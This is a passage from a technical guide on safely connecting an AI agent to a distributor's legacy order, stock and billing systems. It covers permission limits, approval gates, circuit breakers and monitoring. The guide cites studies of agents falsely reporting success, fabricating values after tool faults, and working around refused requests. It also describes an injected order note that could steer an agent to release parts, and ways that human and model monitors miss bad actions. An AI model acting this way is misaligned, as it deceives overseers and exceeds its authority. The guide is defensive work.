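The distributor can combine these findings into a six-step routine. Tests with agents support some of the steps, but nobody has tested the whole routine.

The first step is to write down the contract, meaning everything the agent assumes about an interface. For the "quantity" field on the stock screen, it might look like this:

| Aspect | What the agent assumes |
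|---|---|
| Form | a whole number from 1 to 9,999 |
| Meaning | single items as the customer buys them, so one set of brake pads counts as 1 |
| Timing | free stock falls at once, and the reservation lapses after two hours without confirmation |
| Working practice | staff never pick parts for an unconfirmed reservation |
| Confirmed by | the warehouse systems lead, with the date and software version |

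The warehouse systems lead has to confirm the contract because the agent's operators can only guess at the last two assumptions. Tool descriptions and the agent's notes should carry the contract's version number so that people know which ones to review after a change. This advice is based on the conventional failures, many of which came from unwritten assumptions.

Next, the adapter should validate every call against the contract. It should reject undocumented fields and fill in every setting explicitly, as in the GitHub case. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research APIs silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned counts up to 691 times too large. When the researchers put one wrong filter name in the documentation of nine real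 APIs, agents gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs. Checking each request against the API's published list of parameters cut the rate to 21.0%.

Dip and colleagues also check counts by asking related questions. In the distributor's order system, this must hold:

*urgent orders + orders that are not urgent = all orders*

If 150 of 2,000 orders are urgent, the adapter should get 150 orders when it queries for urgent ones and 1,850 when it queries for the rest, for a total of 2,000. If the API ignores the filter, each query returns all 2,000 orders and the total is 4,000. The extra queries take time, so this check suits an API better than a slow screen interface.

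The third step is to compare versions of the interface. Every night, a program can save the API's description, the labels on the stock screen, the columns of the billing file and the structure of the billing database, and compare them with the previous night's copies. It should also record the agent's model and tool list. Zhang and colleagues found more than 800 incompatibilities in conventional systems by comparing data definitions in a similar way.

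Evidence for agents is more limited. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tested a method for detecting when an agent's stored procedures have gone out of date. The method caught all four version changes, but only three of five data structure changes and six of nine configuration changes. Comparing descriptions cannot detect a change like DBHub's, where the description stays the same.

The fourth step, sending test cases on a schedule, can catch such changes. Each case is a request with a recorded correct answer, and the set should include both ordinary and unusual values. Most cases should only read data. When a case writes data, the adapter should, where possible, write through one route and read the result through another, as Tang and colleagues did, because a single route may introduce the same error in both directions.

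Testing more often limits the damage. If a change affects 40 orders an hour, an hourly test lets through at most about 40 wrong orders, but a daily test could let through 320 over an eight-hour day. The adapter should also run the tests after every announced upgrade.

The fifth step is to watch distributions for sudden shifts across many orders, such as a jump in reported shortages or a fall in the usual free stock. A single wrong value is often too plausible to stand out. Dip and colleagues tested rules learned from normal replies, such as the expected type and range of a value. These rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of runs without a fault. Tracking hundreds of orders together should work better, but this is an inference that the agent experiments did not test.

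The last step is to halt on any change that nobody can explain, because warning the agent is not enough. In tests by Dip and colleagues, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. Warning the models that a result had failed a check reduced this only to 70.1%, while withholding the result reduced it to 1.7%. The models mostly avoided errors by reporting that they could not determine the answer, so in practice the affected orders would wait for a person. The halt should cover only the affected entries. If the integration coordinator has already tested an announced change, the adapter can switch to the new contract and continue.

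### When "quantity" means cartons of 12

Suppose the warehouse reorganises its small parts over a weekend. For 180 of its 6,000 different parts, including oil filters, the stock system now counts cartons of 12 instead of single items. The staff see this as a shelving change and don't tell the integration coordinator. The screen showed 2,400 oil filters on Friday evening and shows 200 on Monday morning, in a field still called "quantity".

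A garage orders 24 filters at £5 each. The agent enters 24, which now reserves 24 cartons of 12, or 288 filters. The garage pays £120 and could receive 264 extra filters, worth £1,320, for free. If a customer wants 240 filters, the agent reads the 200 free cartons as 200 filters and reports a shortage, although 2,400 filters are on the shelves.

| Check on Monday | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
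| The field exists and accepts a whole number | "quantity", 24 | passes |
| The entry does not exceed free stock | 24 out of 200 | passes |
| Free stock falls by the amount entered | from 200 to 176 | passes |
| The order, reservation and invoice agree | 24, 24 and 24 | passes |
| The opening stock matches Friday's closing stock | 200 against 2,400 | fails |

The arithmetic check passes because the entry and the free stock are both in cartons. The end-of-day reconciliation would also pass, since all three systems show 24.

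The comparison with Friday's stock is a scheduled test case. Before the agent starts work at 8:00, the adapter looks up some parts and compares each stock figure with the previous one, allowing for deliveries and orders in between. The stock screen can take 600 entries an hour, so checking 20 parts takes about two minutes. But if the adapter picks them at random, the chance that at least one is among the 180 is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. It should instead check the best-selling part in each product group.

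One surprising figure might be an ordinary stock correction, so the adapter can look up ten more parts from the same group. If all of them have fallen to about a twelfth of their Friday figures, a change of unit is by far the most likely explanation. The adapter then stops entries for that group and alerts the coordinator. If small parts appear in 40 orders an hour and the warehouse doesn't answer until 9:00, 40 orders wait while the other 210 go through as usual.

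This test would work less well if the warehouse switched units one part at a time, as new deliveries arrived. Each change would look like a correction to a single part's quantity, combined with a delivery. Someone at the warehouse would have to report the new unit, or the stock system would have to show it beside the quantity.

Once the coordinator knows about the cartons, a model can draft a repair that divides the quantity by 12. Tests on orders for 12, 24 and 60 filters all pass, but an order for 30 comes to two and a half cartons. If the draft rounds down, the garage pays for 30 filters and receives 24. Rounding up would send it six too many. Sales and the warehouse, not the model, have to decide whether to open cartons. Until they do, the adapter should send any order that is not a multiple of 12 to a clerk.

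## Limiting what the agent may do

When the adapter sends an order for 30 filters to a clerk, it limits what the agent may do by itself. The distributor needs more limits like this, because even a well-tested agent will sometimes be wrong, and someone might steal its passwords.

### More access than any employee

At the distributor, sales staff can enter orders but can't release parts. Warehouse staff can release parts but can't issue invoices, and finance staff can issue invoices but have no access to the stock. An employee who wanted to steal brake pads would need help from another department. The agent has access to all three systems, so it could release the parts, leave out the invoice and mark the order as invoiced by itself, whether deliberately or by mistake.

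Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing access controls miss such sequences because they check each request separately. Each of the agent's actions here would pass. Tallam also discusses the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which someone gets a program with more authority than they have to act for them. For example, a garage that can't release parts itself might write "urgent, please release before invoicing" in an order's notes, and the agent might read this and release them.

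Legacy systems often can't set fine-grained limits on what an account may do. Suppose a distributor's stock system has only two kinds of account, viewer and operator, and an operator can make, change, confirm or cancel any reservation of any size. That may be good enough for warehouse staff, whose colleagues can see what they are doing. The distributor can't add a third kind of account that reserves only what a customer has ordered, so it has to enforce that rule in the adapter. Only the adapter should hold the operator password, because an agent that knows the password can bypass the adapter.

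### How far one integration's credentials reached

In August 2025, attackers used the credentials of a single product, an AI chatbot called Drift, to take data from hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift, made by the sales software firm Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

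According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attackers exported Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August and searched it for more credentials. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also held valid tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

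One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next two days they studied how its support records were organised and looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later and found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

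The tokens were in Salesloft's cloud, so a break-in there exposed every connected customer. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that most customers probably never considered this risk and saw Drift as just an approved app.

The chatbot did nothing wrong, so the incident is little evidence of how agents behave. It does show how much a thief can do with an integration's access, and an agent that connects three systems would be a similar target. Narrow access limited some of the damage, because the stolen tokens for Drift's email product worked only on the Google accounts that companies had connected to it. Salesforce's request limits were little help, since the attackers looked them up first. A limit based on what a website chatbot normally needs could have been much lower.

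### A separate account for each system

Limits work best in combination. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a design in which an action goes ahead only if the agent has permission, the current task covers the action, a rule or a person approves it, and enough budget is left. A person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. The prototype allowed no unauthorised effects in its 33 main test tasks, but these tests mostly show that the software follows its own rules.

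The distributor should start by giving the agent a separate account in each system. The stock account can't open billing, and the billing account can only read the billing database. A thief with the stock account's password could still release parts, but couldn't hide the theft by marking the orders as invoiced. Because the accounts are in the agent's own name, the logs also show which entries it made.

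The IT security lead can restrict these accounts further by accepting logins only from the adapter's own machine. Salesloft published a list of the internet addresses that Drift's traffic should come from, and the attackers connected from addresses not on it, so this restriction would probably have blocked them. Cloudflare recommends this restriction and now replaces the credentials for its integrations every week. In Zhang's design, a permission can also expire or work only a set number of times. For example, permission to release an order could work only once and expire after ten minutes.

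Permissions should shrink when one agent passes work to another. Tallam proposes that an agent should have only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that gave it the job. If the agent passes shortages to a second agent, the second agent might be allowed to read stock levels but not release orders. If a clerk who may not release orders asks the agent to deal with one, the agent should not release it for her. Tallam built a prototype of the component that makes these decisions but has not tested the full design with live agents.

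### A short list of allowed actions

The adapter should provide only the commands that an order needs.

| System | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Order | read orders, mark an order as invoiced | change a price, quantity or delivery address |
| Stock | reserve parts, confirm or cancel its own reservations | change other people's reservations, correct stock counts |
| Billing | add a line for an existing order, read invoices | cancel invoices, change customer accounts |

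Some commands also need conditions. The adapter should release an order or mark it as invoiced only if it finds a valid invoice for that order in the billing database. The garage's note about releasing early then has no effect, however the agent interprets it.

For agents with a longer list of commands, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends using a program that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person.

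People, rather than a model, should write these lists. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had a model sort tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, from their descriptions. In simulations where a rule banned one category, the model failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. The distributor has about ten commands, so the three teams could sort them in an afternoon.

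### Limits on value

A single ceiling on the value of an order is easy to set but catches few mistakes. Under a £10,000 ceiling, the agent could still release 400 sets of brake pads, worth £5,000, instead of 40. The adapter can catch this by comparing each entry with the customer's order. It should never reserve or release more than the customer ordered, or bill a total that differs from the order's.

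The adapter should also add up each customer's releases over the day and apply the ceiling to the total. Three £4,000 orders for the same garage on one morning would each pass the £10,000 check, although a single £12,000 order would go to a clerk. An agent could also split an order to get around the ceiling. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners, one of whom had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended boundary.

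### Limits on rate and on unreconciled work

The damage from a fault depends on how fast the agent works and how long the fault goes unnoticed:

*orders at risk = orders per hour × hours until someone finds the fault*

At 250 orders an hour, a fault found after an hour can affect up to 250 orders. If the average order is worth £500, that puts up to £125,000 at risk.

A rate limit is meant for runaway loops and stolen passwords, so the distributor can set it a little above the normal rate, perhaps at 300 orders an hour. It does nothing about a fault that occurs at normal speed.

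The distributor can reduce the 250 by capping the number of orders the agent has handled but no one has reconciled. With a cap of 50, the agent stops after 12 minutes unless a separate program has confirmed that the records match. The fault can then affect at most 50 orders, worth £25,000, however late anyone notices it.

The hourly billing import makes this cap harder to use. If every order counts as unreconciled until its invoice exists, the agent handles 50 orders and then waits for the next import, so it gets through 400 orders a day instead of 2,000. The distributor can solve this by checking in two stages, the first of which doesn't require an invoice. Every ten minutes, a program compares each order with its reservation and its line in the billing file. About 42 orders arrive between checks, so on a normal day the agent never reaches the cap.

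Orders waiting for an invoice then need a separate, higher cap, because about 250 are waiting just before each import. With a cap of 300, the agent would stop taking new orders 12 minutes after a missed import, long before the first reservations lapse. A third cap can cover releases that no one has yet checked against the warehouse's picking list.

These caps work only for faults that the comparison can detect, so they would not have limited the damage from the switch to cartons of 12. The figures here come from arithmetic, not from tests with agents.

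### Deciding which actions need approval

An approval gate makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes, each with a default policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing, because the action changes nothing | act freely | read the free stock |
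| R1, restorable | the agent puts back the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then notify someone | change an order's internal status |
| R2, compensable | a known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | ask, or use a budget approved in advance | reserve parts |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | release an order |
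| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall or offset the effect | never act alone | send one customer's prices to another |

A command's class can depend on its details. Reserving parts is normally R2, because the agent can cancel the reservation and only an entry in the history remains. But a reservation that triggers the scarce-part rule is R3, because warehouse staff have to restore other customers' reservations. For ordinary reservations, the cap of 50 unreconciled orders can serve as the budget that someone approves in advance.

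The default policies are too strict for some routine work. Deliberately sending information to an outsider counts as R4, even if the sender can delete it later, so an agent that followed the defaults literally could never issue an invoice by itself. The distributor would probably allow invoices within its value limits, because finance can offset a wrong one with a credit note. The classes also don't measure how serious a mistake is, so Waghmare and Sufi recommend using them alongside other limits.

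The researchers assigned classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, of which 333 were R0 and 115 were R4. Many tools come with built-in labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable labels, about a quarter, the built-in label implied a different class from the one the researchers assigned. No built-in label marks an action as compensable. Relying on the built-in labels would have let 20 tools run without an approval that the researchers' classes required, and added approvals for 41 tools that didn't need them.

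Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, all with one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their program would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simple rule that paused every action that changes something would have paused 18. The program caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, its total fell to 18. The distributor's agent has no reason to browse the web, so the program would have no such advantage over the simple rule there.

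The classes also didn't reduce the number of approvals. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have requested 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule.

The validation is weak. The researchers drafted the classes with help from AI, and only Sufi reviewed them. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings, yet only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. The replay also never paused a running agent, so it can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions. The classes still give the three teams a useful vocabulary, but each team has to work out which class fits its own system.

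Blocking everything that looks irreversible has a drawback too, because many legitimate jobs end in a step that no one can fully reverse, such as dispatching a van. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that refuses any change it can't find a way to reverse. They used six fairly small models on airline, shop and telecoms tasks, and average scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The weaker models often did better on airline tasks with the gate, but the strongest model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173.

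### How carefully people review requests

An approval gate only helps if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Three studies from 2026 measured how often people do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Yan asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

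| Study | What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one dangerous command among many routine ones | 86.4% |
| Yan | a plain description of every action | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | a short description | 55.0% |
| | the exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| | the details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% |
| | the same facts, arranged around the action's consequences | 24.2% |

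The studies differ too much to compare directly. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, and the company was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its test was the most realistic in one respect, because bad requests were rare, as they are in real work. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues saw an unsafe request half the time, so they had more reason to look closely.

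Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In normal use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's individual requests but reject 39% of its plans. They may pay more attention when they get fewer requests about bigger decisions, although plans may also contain more to object to. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a habit of clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

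Letting people set rules in advance did not solve the problem. In another of Yan's groups, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions the agent carried out in this group.

The best-supported improvement is to give the reviewer more of the relevant facts. Hossain and colleagues designed their last screen for cases in which a harmless-looking step completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps earlier, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, and it now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer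 knows where the contents came from.

At the distributor, "release order 5512, £4,000" also looks fine unless the clerk can see that two earlier releases to the same garage bring the day's total to £12,000. The screen should show that total and the customer's original order, and link to the records. The approval should cover only the exact entry the clerk saw. Most of the improvement in the study came from adding facts. The further gain from rearranging them, 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, could be due to chance.

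The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the best screen. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 2,000 daily orders would take more than 18 hours, while reviewing only the 100 that don't fit the rules would take 55 minutes. The distributor should therefore use approval gates for those 100 and for orders above £10,000, and divide them between two clerks so that neither sees many more than 50 a day. It can also include a few deliberately wrong proposals each week, which the adapter will never carry out, to measure how many the clerks catch. These two measures are inferences from the studies, which did not test them.

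If a program can check something, the distributor shouldn't rely on a clerk to notice it. Hossain and colleagues also used the program behind their screen as an automatic gate. With one agent, an unsafe action went through in 43.3% of test runs without the gate and 5.0% with it.

### Circuit breakers

After five failed calls in a row, the adapter's circuit breaker could stop all entries on the stock screen for ten minutes. The adapter would then send one harmless enquiry. If the screen responds, work resumes, and if not, the adapter waits another ten minutes.

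Each system needs its own breaker, but when one trips, it has to affect work in the other systems too. While the stock screen is down, the adapter should stop adding billing lines for new orders, or customers will receive invoices for parts that no one has reserved.

Error messages alone are a poor trigger for the breaker, because silent failures don't produce any. The breaker should also count entries that the adapter has refused and records that don't match. If the agent tries to release too many parts five times in a row, the fault is in the agent, even though the stock screen is working. The breaker can reset itself after a technical fault, but after a run of wrong entries the operations manager should find the cause before it resets.

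Circuit breakers come from conventional software, and there is little evidence on how well they work with agents. Anthropic's coding agent has something similar. When its automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to requesting a person's approval for each action. This is a weak fallback, given how few dangerous commands people caught in the company's experiment. The distributor would do better to put the orders in a queue.

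### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have a well-developed version of this idea for aircraft and spacecraft. The Simplex architecture lets a complex controller that no one can fully verify run a machine while a simpler, trusted controller is ready to take over. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a switch between the two controllers. For example, a neural network might fly a drone while the monitor tracks the drone's speed and height. If either nears its safe limit, the switch transfers control to a basic, verified autopilot.

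The main advantage is that engineers can base the safety argument on the monitor and the simple controller, then replace the complex controller without redoing the argument. At the distributor, the agent is the complex controller, the adapter's checks are the monitor, and the simple controller is the set of fixed rules for ordinary orders, with a queue for the clerks. The distributor can fully test the rule "never release more than the customer ordered", and the rule still holds after a change of model.

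The analogy is limited because, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes in applying a similar idea to changes in cloud systems, such safeguards usually protect machines whose safe limits engineers can state formally. Business actions are separate steps, and whether one is right often depends on what it means. Engineers can write a formula for a drone's safe height, but not for whether "same as last time" refers to the garage's last order or the one before. A safeguard for business actions can therefore only establish that an action is probably right.

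Switching to the fixed rules also achieves less than switching a drone to autopilot. An autopilot can steer the drone back to a safe height, but the fixed rules can't recall a van, so the adapter has to intervene before the agent acts. Stopping causes problems too, because orders miss their vans while they wait in the queue.

The monitor may also lack information it needs, because the adapter receives only what the old systems display. A stock screen that counts in cartons looks normal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates breaks the conditions that would let engineers replace the complex part freely. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, uses the same separation between the AI and a trusted check but acknowledges that it doesn't inherit the formal guarantees. The distributor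 doesn't inherit them either, so it still has to retest the whole connection after a change of model.

### Five faults under the limits

The distributor can test its limits on paper by listing faults and working out what would stop each one.

| Fault | What stops it | Orders affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a zero and tries to release 400 sets instead of 40 | the comparison with the order | none |
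| A thief uses the stock password from another machine | the restriction on where logins come from | none |
| The stock screen stops responding | the circuit breaker, after five failed calls | a few, which wait in the queue |
| The stock screen reports releases as successful but doesn't save them | the cap on unchecked releases | up to 50 |
| The warehouse starts counting small parts in cartons of 12 | none of these limits | about 40 an hour until someone notices |

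An approval gate would not reliably catch the last fault either, because a clerk would see 24 filters in both the order and the entry. The distributor still needs the morning comparison with Friday's stock.

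## Monitoring results in the systems themselves

The agent's log recorded the garage's brake pads as confirmed while the stock system still listed them as waiting. The adapter's limits would not have caught this, because they check what the agent sends, and the agent had sent the right entry. To find out whether an order went through, the distributor has to check the order, stock and billing systems afterwards. The evidence that these checks are necessary comes from tests with agents, but most of the methods for doing them come from conventional business software, and researchers have tested few of those methods with agents.

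### Agents that report success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations conducted by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents worked on simulated databases, so Advani could compare each closing message with the final records. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failures (36%). The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to justify the claim rather than check it.

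False claims made up nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the difference, because the evidence comes from one type of task with 15 false claims. If the hypothesis is right, a separate program that checks the agent's results could help the distributor in the same way.

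Stronger models also stop too early. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repairing faults in running business applications, in 3,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of these it declared the job complete. In 782 failed attempts, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. The highest reasoning setting cost more than twice as much as the lowest and raised the average success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

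Entering an order is much easier than these repairs, so the distributor should expect far fewer failures. But a reservation can also be on the screen at 10:05 and gone by 12:05, and an agent that checked only at 10:05 would report success.

Checking each step separately doesn't solve the problem either. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent did change the limit, but the user's search screen still requested only 100 results. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, telling agents which actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

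### What agents notice when a tool returns wrong data

A tool's success message can be as misleading as the agent's own report. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) describes 1,920 trials on 24 tasks involving simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In most trials, a program between the agent and its tools introduced one fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed fields produced error messages. The fourth kind of fault let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

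| What the tool returned | How often the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

In the baseline (last row), the tool had worked, but agents still reported a problem in about a quarter of cases, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they recognised a wrong value.

The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. Kraishan points out that a value the agent only reads affects its report but not the records. The distributor's agent copies what it reads into other systems, so its mistakes would do more damage. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), corrupted tool results lowered the success rates of agents analysing data by 26 to 39 percentage points.

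Kraishan's results also rule out checking an agent by running it twice and comparing the runs. Even without faults, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied the answers agents give after a fault. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files and databases and a local web server. Each task has a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it. Over 2,100 runs with faults, agents answered correctly in 45.6% and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the other 17.3% they fabricated an answer, meaning that they presented wrong or unsupported values as fact. The type of fault made a large difference:

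| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The agents' usual mistake was to accept bad data the first time it appeared. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported a total of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

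Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues used two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-V4 was the most accurate of the four and fabricated in only 5.5% of its runs, but in 27.2% of those with incomplete data. Some newer models are more careful, such as GPT-5.6 Luna in the airline tests by He and colleagues.

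In RetryRealistic, removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Kraishan's trials, models with extended reasoning detected fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. Both results could be right, because the first comparison tested the same models with and without reasoning, while the second tested different versions of a model. The distributor still can't rely on a reasoning model to catch bad data.

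Instructions were not enough in either study. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but they detected 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. This reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it when data was incomplete, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

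Making the check compulsory seems to work better. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents produced computer-aided designs either in a single attempt or with tools. Silent failures fell from 21% in single attempts to 3% with tools for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 10% to none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper attributes the improvement to checking when the agent claims to have finished. There were only 39 attempts per setup, but the distributor can easily apply the idea by having the adapter refuse to mark an order as done until it has reread the reservation and the invoice.

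### Monitoring by a second model

Kaynar and colleagues first tried having a second model decide whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model could not verify the figures, so it could do little more than judge whether they looked plausible.

Their final version uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than the four models it monitors. Once a tool has returned an error, it reviews each of the agent's steps and can send advice. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

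1. For sums, averages and counts, code recomputes the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' output, and rejects the answer if none of them is there.
3. If the answer contains nothing that code can check, the agent has to restate it.
4. The model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection does limited harm. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, fabrication fell only to 13.4%, so the model was useful once it was given a question it could answer.

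Code did better on the figures because most tool output is structured. Code can check definitively whether a number appears in a column or equals the column's sum, and confident wording in the agent's report can't affect the result. When Advani had five models judge whether agents had actually completed their tasks, the models tended to accept confident closing messages. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

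A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on a similar test, but it would still be a poor alarm for the distributor. About 7% of the conversations in the test contained a false claim, and when the classifier flagged 10% of the conversations, half of the flags were correct. If only 0.5% of the distributor's orders were wrong, the same classifier would raise over 100 false alarms a day and find about seven of the day's ten wrong orders.

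Code can also fail when it has nothing independent to compare with. On incomplete data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the fourth check didn't reduce it at all. A total based on half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. In 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data, the monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and none occurred.

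Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that performed even worse. It withheld answers after repeated errors or when they contained a number that wasn't in the tools' output. The second rule also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. The monitor withheld GPT-4o-mini's answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, but withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

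Gurram's scoring program was much more reliable because it worked out the correct result from the original request and compared the agent's calls, the resulting records and the answer with it. The program and human reviewers disagreed in 18 cases, and the recomputed data supported the program in 16 and the reviewers in none. Gurram also changed one detail in the agents' first call, such as the city in a weather request. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when the program scored the answers, but by only 2.5 percentage points when a panel of three models judged the same answers.

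A second model is more useful if it sees the outcome instead of the agent's account of it. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that received only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The distributor can use code to compare quantities and prices, and a second model for questions such as whether the agent correctly interpreted "same as last time". That model should get the customer's earlier orders and the new reservation, but not the agent's summary.

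### Identifiers, a call log and independent reads

To compare records of one event in three systems, a program first has to find them. The order number is usually enough, unless the order is split into two deliveries, such as 30 sets now and 10 next week. The adapter can then add a suffix to the order number, so that 5512-1 and 5512-2 each have their own reservation, billing line and release. It should assign this identifier before the first entry and reuse it for every retry, so that two reservations for 5512-1 are clearly a duplicate. If the stock system has no room for the suffix, the adapter can keep a list that links each identifier to the system's own reservation number.

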